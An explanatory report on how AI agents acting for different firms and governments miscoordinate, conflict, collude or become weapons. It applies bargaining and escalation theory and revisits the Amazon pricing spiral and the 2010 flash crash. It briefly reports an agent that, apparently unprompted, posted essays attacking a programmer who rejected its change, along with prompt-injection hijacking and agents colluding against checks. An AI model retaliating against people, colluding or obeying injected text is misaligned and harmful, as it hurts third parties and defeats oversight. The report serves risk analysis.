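# Conflict, miscommunication and weaponisation among AI agents acting for different governments and firms

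## What it means for AI agents of different owners to interact

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that uses other software to work towards a goal over many steps. Companies use agents to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and answer customers. Armed forces use them to sort intelligence. As these uses spread, the agents of one firm or government begin to interact with those of another. These interactions can go wrong even when neither agent is faulty. The agents can misunderstand each other, draw their owners into a dispute, or become a means of attack.

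### What an agent is, and whom it serves

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model and two layers of software. The model plans. The "harness" turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text the model can process. The "scaffold" supplies tools such as web access, files, memory and other companies' services. The agent plans a step, acts, observes what happened, and repeats until the task is done.

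Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. A purchasing program that sends an offer, reads the supplier's reply and revises the offer qualifies, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops does not. The harness can also contain checkpoints where the loop halts until a person approves the next step. These checkpoints determine how far the agent can go alone.

An agent's principal is the person, firm or government on whose behalf it acts. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, take the term from economics and law. It can mislead because, as Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, an agent in law is someone with authority to bind a principal, while an agent in computer science is only software that pursues goals. They find that existing contract and liability law only partly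 settles whether a promise made by such software binds anyone.

A cross-owner interaction is any exchange between agents that act for different principals, whether or not the agents converse. Two pricing programs that track each other's posted prices are interacting, and so are two coding agents that edit the same file.

When two agents belong to the same company, someone there can read both agents' instructions and logs, settle a disagreement between them, and switch both off. Agents from different companies have no common supervisor. Each company also holds private information that it has good reason to keep, such as the most a buyer would pay. The buyer cannot change what the seller's agent is allowed to do, and may not know what that agent has permission to promise. Making each agent more faithful to its principal does not solve this, because two perfectly obedient agents will still conflict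 if their principals want different things.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the resulting failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that want the same outcome. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following the American convention, and another to pull over to the left, following the Indian convention. They then put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the researchers built in the incompatibility, the experiment shows how such a failure works but is weak evidence of how often it would happen between cars from two manufacturers.

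Conflict is a failure to reach a cooperative outcome because the principals' aims differ. Hammond and colleagues define it as any result, among parties with partly opposed interests, that could be improved for one party without making the others worse off. This definition is wide enough to include both war and an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Among government uses, military command worries them most. If rival states rely on systems that recommend or make decisions quickly, and those systems tend towards forceful responses, the conflict could escalate, with each response more severe than the last.

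Collusion is cooperation that harms third parties or breaks the rules of the setting. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose by more than a quarter where two stations competed. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents. A system that learns from its profits can arrive at high prices without anyone instructing it to collude.

The lines between miscoordination, conflict and collusion are blurry. Two principals hardly ever want exactly the same thing, so calling a failure between their agents miscoordination is always an approximation. The distinction is still useful because greater capability should affect the three differently. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to fix much miscoordination. Conflict and collusion come from incentives, which more capable agents may pursue to worse effect. Hammond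 and colleagues also allow that such agents might instead help, by searching a wider range of settlements than human negotiators do, monitoring agreements, or mediating.

Seven risk factors, in their account, make any of these failures more likely:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent holds facts relevant to a joint decision that the other lacks.
- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, alters how the whole group behaves.
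- **Selection pressures:** training and market competition favour agents with undesirable habits, such as aggression.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** neither side can make a believable promise, so both lose a deal that they would have preferred.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members had.
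- **Multi-agent security:** contact among many agents opens new routes for attack.

The factors overlap. Hidden information may start a conflict, feedback may then escalate it, and lack of trust may keep the parties from ending it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published AI risks, now includes a multi-agent category with the same three failures and seven factors.

### What an owner can still control

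How far a firm can protect itself depends on who else governs the place where its agent works. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent, as an insurer might in an internal claims pipeline. That organisation sets the goals and permissions, controls the network, reads all the logs, and can test the whole system before release.

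Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with rules they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because both work within one international framework. Each participant can see and control less than it could if it owned every agent. It cannot inspect the design or running state of other participants' agents. Its logs cover only its own side, which hampers attribution (establishing which agent acted and which principal is responsible for it). It cannot copy the full system into a test environment, because parts of that system belong to others. Once its agent has made a binding commitment or sent data to another party, it cannot reverse the step alone. It must rely on the other party's cooperation, a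 contract or a court, and these remedies work at human speed.

In *open environments* there is no agreement either. No authority can require agents to carry identification, compel their owners to disclose anything, or shut down a troublesome group of agents. An owner may not know whom the other party acts for, or even whether it is an AI. Reid and colleagues advise owners to treat every counterparty there as a possible adversary. An owner can limit its agent to a narrow set of actions, or join voluntary identity and reputation schemes, though these remain immature.

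A firm can change tier without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers, it leaves singular governance when a customer sends an agent of their own. The scheme also applies to states, because Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit of governing authority. If two governments had no agreement about their agents, those agents would interact in the open tier, however strict each government's domestic rules were.

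### Three ways an agent becomes a weapon

An AI agent may attack because its owner ordered it to, as when a government or criminal group directs it to break into a rival's network.

An outsider can also hijack someone else's agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker places text where the agent will process it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 such attempts in 72 hours. The figure does not measure how many succeeded.

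An agent on an ordinary task may also attack a third party without being asked to by its owner or an outsider. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a minor case. A programmer maintaining a public software resource rejected a change that an agent had requested. The agent then posted essays accusing the programmer of prejudice against AIs, apparently with no human prompting.

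Each of these calls for a different response. Threats of punishment may deter a government from ordering attacks, but they can't stop a hijacking that the agent's owner hasn't noticed. Filters on incoming text help against hijackers, but not when the owner ordered the attack. When harm arises from an ordinary task, the owner has to review the agent's instructions and permissions. The victim may see much the same hostile activity in every case, so Tang and Saadé want records that show how authority passed through a system as well as what the system did. Without them, a state could retaliate against a government whose agent a third party had hijacked.

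### Where firms and governments use agents now

Most company agents still work inside the company that uses them. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found two dominant patterns: internal agents whose output a person or a test can check, and outward-facing agents with narrow duties and strict limits. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several of its own business functions.

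An agent acting for one owner therefore often deals with a person acting for another. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that procurement agents already negotiate terms and close deals at scale while companies work out how much authority to give them. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to bargain with human suppliers within set limits. Agents from HappyRobot negotiate freight rates for operators such as DHL, mostly with human carriers.

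Trading and pricing come closer to direct interaction between machines. Large retailers run software that changes prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, and Tesla's Autobidder sells power from a large battery in South Australia. Google and Meta offer tools that bid for advertising space in automated auctions, though these tools do not yet use language-model agents.

In customer service, the broadcaster SiriusXM has an agent that can grant refunds, and the insurer Allianz has one that settles simple claims. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to buy things through Mastercard, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase. The closest example to cyber defence in Reid and colleagues' survey is incident response. The telecoms firm Telstra has tried out agents that detect a network outage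 and move critical applications to healthy hardware, but this task doesn't involve an opponent who reacts to what the agents do.

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that governments are moving from tools that answer questions to systems that act. The most concrete numbers come from the US military. According to Breaking Defense, by mid-April 2026 its staff had built more than 103,000 agents with a Google tool in under five weeks and had used them in 1.1 million sessions. A session is one use by one person, so the average agent had run about eleven times. Popular agents draft reports on unclassified networks, and many might not pass the loop test described earlier. Fewer than half of the Defense Department's employees use AI at all, according to Fortune (2026).

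Other military systems are used closer to combat. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets themselves, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. A defence intelligence official not involved in the project expected that governing all the agents across the department would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). During the war in Iran, US forces used Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's Claude model to sift classified data, and the systems suggested hundreds of targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first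 fighting force'*.

Diplomats have gone less far in using AI agents. According to the Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), AI now drafts speeches, sorts consular emails and simulates negotiations, and will probably remain a tool for diplomats in the short term. In April 2026 the US State Department's acting chief data and AI officer said the department's work on agents was in the "exploration stage", FedScoop reported.

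AI agents of different governments are not yet known to deal with each other directly, though they could be doing so in secret. In an essay for the NYU Center on International Cooperation, a researcher who has built simulated embassies was still urging governments to test diplomatic agents in low-stakes pilots before deploying them. Indirect contact is easy to imagine. One state's agents might monitor the movements of another state's forces while the commanders of those forces act on advice from their own agents.

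### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have observed little direct contact between agents of different owners, so they reason from related cases. Bargaining theory can explain why competent parties fail to reach a deal that both would prefer, though not how often language-model agents will fail this way. Older trading and pricing programs competed against real rivals for real money, but their abilities were far narrower than those of current agents. Simulated crises place current models in the role of governments, but launching a missile in a simulation has no real consequences.

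Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, as the driving test did with its two conventions, but their settings are small and artificial. Security tests show that an agent can be broken into under conditions the tester chose. A firm usually cannot test a complete cross-owner system because it has no access to the other side's agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that the firm build stand-ins, but these are only as good as its guesses about the originals.

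Recorded incidents are the most realistic evidence but also the most selective. Public databases include only harms that have become public, as Reid and colleagues note, and firms have reputations to protect, so the subtle failures they catch internally mostly go unreported.

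## What bargaining and escalation theory predicts

Theories of bargaining and escalation are decades older than AI agents, and most were developed to explain how states behave. They also apply to AI agents with different owners because these agents, like states, often have no authority above them that can enforce a deal.

### Why a deal normally exists

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) bases its account of war on the losses that fighting causes. Whatever a war settles, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and avoid those losses. An explanation of war must therefore show what kept the two sides from agreeing, as well as why each wanted what they fought over.

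Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 10. A can expect 60 from fighting, less 10 in costs, so any share above 50 is better for A than a fight. B can expect 40 less 10, so B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 30, which means giving A less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to a fight if A's share is between 50 and 70, which is called the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

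The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, which is 20 here. A change in the odds moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100. B would get a much worse deal, but there would still be a deal that both preferred to fighting.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it; neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake; and the prize can be divided. If it can't be, as with a throne, the parties could still draw lots. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests that two countries could let a war simulator they both trust decide who gets a territory. With the numbers above, A would get 60 on average instead of the 50 it would get from war, and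 B would get 40 instead of 30. The loser would still have to hand over the territory, and Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem.

Fearon sets aside cases where leaders start wars that mainly harm other people. Delegating to an agent can bring that problem back. Suppose A's agent is scored only on the share it wins, with nothing deducted for legal fees or a ruined business relationship. It will ignore those losses and refuse anything below 60, although its principal would accept 51. If B's agent is scored the same way, the bargaining range shrinks to the single point 60.

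### When private information closes the range

Now suppose A has a capability that B doesn't know about, and A believes its chance of winning is 0.85. A wants at least 75. B still puts A's chance at 0.6 and offers at most 70, so no share satisfies both. In general, no agreement is possible when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than their combined costs. Here the estimates differ by 25 points and the combined costs are 20.

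A could tell B about the capability, but Fearon argues that B has little reason to believe A, because a weak A would make the same claim to get a better deal. Proving the capability may also destroy the advantage, since B can prepare once it learns the plan of attack. This problem is acute in cyber conflict, where revealing a flaw in B's network lets B repair it. A may then have only costly and dangerous ways to show its strength, including fighting.

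A party may also refuse a good deal to protect its reputation. Fearon notes that a state may fight over something minor so that other states don't conclude it will yield. A firm whose agent bargains with thousands of suppliers has a similar reason to let individual deals fail.

Clifton draws on a result by Fey and Ramsay (2011) about when peace is possible despite such secrets. A settlement has to give each side at least what the strongest version of that side would expect from fighting. In the example, the strongest A needs 75 and the strongest B needs 30, which together exceed the 100 available. If each side lost 12.5 by fighting instead of 10, they would need 72.5 and 27.5, and 100 would be just enough. Hidden strength is therefore more likely to prevent a settlement when fighting causes smaller losses, as it may with automated attacks.

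### When neither side can promise to keep the deal

Two sides can also fight when they agree on the facts. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise from the original 0.6 to 0.85 next year. A will then accept no less than 75, so B can expect at most 25 later, and as little as 5 if A bargains hard. If B fights now, it gets 30 on average, which is more than it can get by waiting.

A would gladly promise to leave B with 35 for good, but B knows that A will have reason to reopen the deal once A is stronger. In Fearon's account, B attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack.

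Giving B a larger share in advance may not prevent a fight. Fearon also considers a prize that the parties divide again in every period. Even if A offers B the entire prize in the first period, before the balance shifts, B still prefers to fight under the odds used here if it values the next period at least roughly three-quarters as much as the present one. A would do better to limit its own growth, or transfer part of the source of its new strength to B, if it can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies the argument to states racing to build superhuman AI, and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive war.

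An advantage to striking first creates a commitment problem even when neither side is getting stronger. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. A deal must then give A between 55 and 65 to keep both sides from attacking, which is half the original range. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the range disappears. Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range and leaves less room for bluffing and mistakes.

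### Fear and misreading

Even when neither side wants to fight, each may fear that the other is about to attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

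In a simple game devised by Schelling, such fears do not gradually turn a small danger into a large one when the players are calculating. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking by accident or irrationally, whatever it has decided. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 0.5, and both sides attack if either side's chance is above that level. If both are below it, fear adds nothing to the original danger.

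Schelling found a spiral among people who shoot from nervousness, and another in imperfect warning systems. A detector that misses fewer real attacks usually raises more false alarms. A side that feels threatened makes its detector more sensitive, and so becomes more likely to retaliate against an attack that never happened. This gives the other side reason to make its own detector more sensitive. The process settles only if the product of the two sides' reaction strengths is less than one. Intrusion detectors that trigger automatic countermeasures could form the same loop. Fearon notes that Powell has disputed whether rational adversaries can fall into a spiral of mutual fear at all.

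Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes a slower process, a spiral in which states exaggerate each other's hostility. A state that arms to protect itself also becomes able to threaten its neighbours. They arm in response and come to see the first state as an enemy, although everyone might have settled for being secure. His *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) adds that behaviour alone rarely reveals such a spiral, because greed and fear can produce the same hostile act. Historians have to search the archives, and even then they disagree. An AI agent that sees only the other side's network traffic has much less evidence.

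A conciliatory policy is dangerous when the other side really is aggressive. In the lecture notes *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera also points out that a spiral doesn't always involve a mistake. A state may know that its defences threaten others but see no other way to be safe. In other cases, it wrongly expects threats to make an opponent yield, and answers resistance with more threats. Or it may not realise what the opponent considers vital. In 1950, the United States failed to see how much China wanted American forces kept away from the Yalu river. Better information would help with these mistakes, but not when one side can't be safe without endangering the other.

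An owner can write a mistaken assumption about deterrence into an agent's instructions. For example, an owner who tells an agent to "answer each intrusion more strongly until the intrusions stop" is assuming that stronger responses deter intruders. The agent may keep following this instruction long after the evidence suggests that the assumption is wrong.

### How quickly a dispute can grow

Whether a dispute escalates or fades depends on how severe each reply is compared with the act it answers. If each reply is 1.2 times as severe, the 20th is 1.2<sup>20</sup>, or about 38, times as severe as the first act. If each reply is 0.8 times as severe, the 20th is about 1 per cent as severe as the first act.

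A dispute can escalate without either side intending it. If both mean to answer in kind but overestimate the harm they suffered by 20 per cent, each response is 1.2 times as severe as the last. If they instead answer at 80 per cent of the harm they think they suffered, this factor falls to 0.96 and the dispute slowly dies out. Restraint by one side may also be enough. If A answers at 1.2 times the harm it suffered and B at 0.8 times, each exchange multiplies the severity by 0.96, which satisfies Schelling's condition for stability.

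The factor determines whether a dispute grows, while the speed of the replies determines how long people have to step in. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it:

| Time between replies | Time to the 20th reply | Replies within ten minutes | Severity by then, at a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 days | 0 | 1 |
| One hour | 20 hours | 0 | 1 |
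| One minute | 20 minutes | 10 | About 6 |
| Ten seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 60 | About 56,000 |

No real dispute would grow 56,000-fold, because the agents would first run out of money, targets or permissions. But at ten seconds a reply, they would reach those limits before anyone could intervene. A checkpoint that halts the exchange after five replies limits the severity to about 2.5 times that of the first act, however fast the agents are. If each reply is only 0.8 times as severe as the one before, faster replies end the dispute sooner, so speed is not harmful in itself.

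A constant factor is a simplification. Sellers' pricing programs have produced runaway prices that roughly follow this pattern, but nobody has measured the factor for agents of rival governments, and language models' behaviour in simulated crises is only indirect evidence of its value.

### Failing without a conflict

Agents can also fail when there is nothing to fight over. Suppose two firms' agents arrange a delivery and write the date in numbers. Either convention works if both use it:

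| | B writes the day first | B writes the month first |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes the day first** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A writes the month first** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Each agent may correctly follow its own firm's practice and still miss the delivery, as the cars trained on American and Indian conventions blocked the ambulance. If each agent picks a convention at random, they fail half the time. Trying again doesn't necessarily help, because two agents that both switch after every failure could keep missing each other indefinitely.

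Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve a pure coordination problem, because they could simply talk. AI agents can usually talk too, but first they have to notice that they are using different conventions. If one agent writes the day first and the other writes the month first, "3/4" is a valid date for both, so neither gets an error message.

Coordination problems also arise in ordinary bargaining. In the original example, both sides prefer any share for A between 50 and 70 to fighting. If A's agent insists that A's fair share is 65 and B's agent insists that it is 55, they may fight over a difference smaller than the cost of the fight. Clifton therefore worries about agents that use different formulas for a fair split, even if each formula is reasonable.

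### What changes when the parties are AI agents

Clifton expects advanced AI to change how well parties can make binding commitments, whether they can rewrite their own goals or create successors, and how well they can predict each other. Each of these changes could make conflict more or less likely.

Two agents built on the same model are more likely to choose the same date format without discussing it, and to make the same mistakes. If two unrelated systems each misread a harmless signal as an attack one time in ten, both will do so about one time in a hundred. Two identical copies might both do so one time in ten, in which case an owner who uses one copy to check the other would gain little.

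Software could in principle solve the problem of the rising power by making commitments binding. If A, the rising power, could hand its future bargaining to a program that always left B at least 35, and B could verify that nobody would alter the program, B would no longer have a reason to fight now.

Agents could also use the same ability to commit themselves to threats. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that parties who care about consequences have reason to commit as early as possible, but that committing too soon can be disastrous. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash. In Clifton's version, the winner gains 1, the driver who swerves loses 1, and each loses 10 in a crash.

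*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a version of the game of chicken for AI systems. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too. Greater transparency would help a party detect a dangerous commitment early, but it would also make such commitments more attractive, because a commitment can only influence the other party if that party sees it.

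Whether highly capable systems would avoid this trap is disputed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an AI could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends only a method for keeping small overlaps between demands from becoming disasters. Clifton suggests that an agent commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a specified fair split. This fails if the two sides calculate fairness differently.

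**Code that the other side can read.** In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players submit programs that can read each other. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, they cooperate and neither gains by submitting something else, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

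The identity test is fragile because a one-character difference between the programs leads to defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more flexible program that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's cooperation depends on a proof about the other.

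Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about each other. This is closer to the situation of real agents, which may know only that they share a model family. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased cooperation. The researchers treat this as a warning, because cooperation in their model represents collusion between agents that should be checking each other. Two governments might make their agents transparent to each other to avoid a clash, but the same kind of transparency could help two sellers' agents keep prices high.

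Inspection also has practical limits, because it is much harder to prove how a language model will behave than how a few lines of code will. Clifton adds that the code a party shows may not be the code that controls its actions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to read the other side's strategy approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive. Even with perfect inspection, the parties would still have to bargain over how to divide a prize, because readable programs can sustain many divisions.

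**Making threats less harmful.** A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his agent to treat a threat to burn the $100 as seriously as the threat to buy the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns it, Bob's business is unharmed.

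Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 101 threat scenarios. A good implementation had to make the model respond to the money-burning threat exactly as it had originally responded to the harmful one. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Further training matched the original responses best, closely followed by a three-step procedure that detected the money-burning threat, translated it into the harmful one, and asked the model to respond to the translation in a fresh conversation. The three-step procedure changed the model's other behaviour least.

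The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats. A larger gap is that the experiment tested only how the target responded, not whether a threatener like Alice would trust the arrangement and choose the harmless threat. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares equally about both threats, but if it does, she has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. To give her a reason, Clifton would make the surrogate slightly easier to threaten, while Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to yield to threats against the real goal.

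Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the parties' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them better off, whatever those strategies originally were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and bargaining power doesn't shift. But DiGiovanni warns that AIs or their human overseers might make incompatible commitments first, or weaken the other side's reasons to accept the change.

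### SIPRI's cyber scenario

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe how conflict might escalate when one state uses an AI agent to break into networks and another uses one to defend them. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks work better, and the defending agent learns that active defence works better than passive defence. Without proper human oversight and rules to manage escalation, the two sides enter a spiral of cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

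The scenario is plausible, but most of its steps are assumptions. The agents have to learn from their results, either in training or in use, and their owners have to reward success without accounting for the harm from retaliation. Aggression must work better than restraint, which may not be true for a defender who could lose more by provoking an attacker than by quietly fixing a vulnerability. The defender also needs permission to act outside its own network. Each response must be severe enough to escalate the exchange, and the damage must spread beyond computers. The SIPRI essay offers no evidence about how likely this sequence is or when it might occur. It calls for neutral test environments in which models from different companies can interact. Such tests could check whether agents learn to prefer aggression.

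Fearon criticised older accounts of spirals because they didn't explain why the parties failed to stop and negotiate once they saw the damage growing. In the SIPRI scenario, the governments might fail to negotiate because they have too little time, don't know whose agent attacked them, or can't show that they have restrained their own agents. A spiral that lasted for weeks would need an explanation other than lack of time.

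## Earlier automated systems that clashed across owners

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon drove up the price of a book, probably for several weeks. Each round of increases took a day, and either seller could have stopped it at any time, but neither was watching.

### The 23-million-dollar book

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen writes that a colleague went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text. The colleague found used copies from $35.54 and two sellers offering new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

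Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, kept reloading the page until he worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule makes some sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it charged enough to cover that purchase and relied on its better ratings to attract customers.

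Together, the rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every daily cycle. This multiplier is the reaction factor from the previous section, calculated here from values that are, unusually, known. At that rate the price doubles roughly every three days. If bordeebook's price began near $135, it needed about 51 cycles to reach $23.7 million. The large markup affected only how fast the price rose. Because profnath undercut by just 0.17 per cent, any markup much above that would eventually have pushed the price up.

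The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, so somebody evidently noticed. Eisen mentions no buyer, and there was probably no harm. If either program had capped its price at $1,000, a climb starting at $135 would have ended within about nine days.

### The flash crash of May 2010

A year earlier, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

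In their account, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time on a day when markets were already unsettled. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. It set its program to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price and no time limit.

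Trading volume was high that afternoon, but it didn't reflect plentiful buyers as it usually does. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon sold what they had bought, often to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The fund's program counted these trades as market activity, so its rule called for selling another 900 contracts for every 10,000 that the traders passed among themselves.

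By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard triggers when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through until the exchange reopens with an auction. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

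Individual shares kept falling for some minutes after the E-mini began to recover. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered to $39.51, all within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, many for small investors, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

### An argument that good data did not settle

Kirilenko and colleagues examined account-level records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the calmer days. The fund was selling 75,000 contracts, which was too many for them to absorb. The combined holdings of all short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days. On this reading, no program malfunctioned, though one had a carelessly designed rule.

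US authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who was spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his layering program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day, and those orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders but not causing the crash, and his program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

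Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, had already argued that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash. In their data, orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They side with the regulators' original account, but concede they can't rule out that another firm's program was reacting to those orders.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer suggestive evidence for a different weakness, which is reliance on traders who keep prices in line by buying in one market and selling in another. When these traders stopped, the fund could sell only to the buyers in its own market. An INSEAD Knowledge summary of the research adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

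It is not even certain that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that one public price feed had been falling increasingly behind. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label late trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so either or both may have brought buyers back. The researchers had market data stamped to the millisecond, but they did not have the trading programs. Investigators of a clash between two companies' agents will usually have much less evidence.

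### Circuit breakers

The market-wide circuit breakers in force in 2010 were not triggered, because the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the rules that followed. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a single share for five minutes after a sharp price move. These pauses came after the trade that triggered them, so a mistaken order could cause one. In 2012 the SEC therefore approved price bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band, and if the price does not return within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

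The SEC also tightened the market-wide rules. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. now stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the day.

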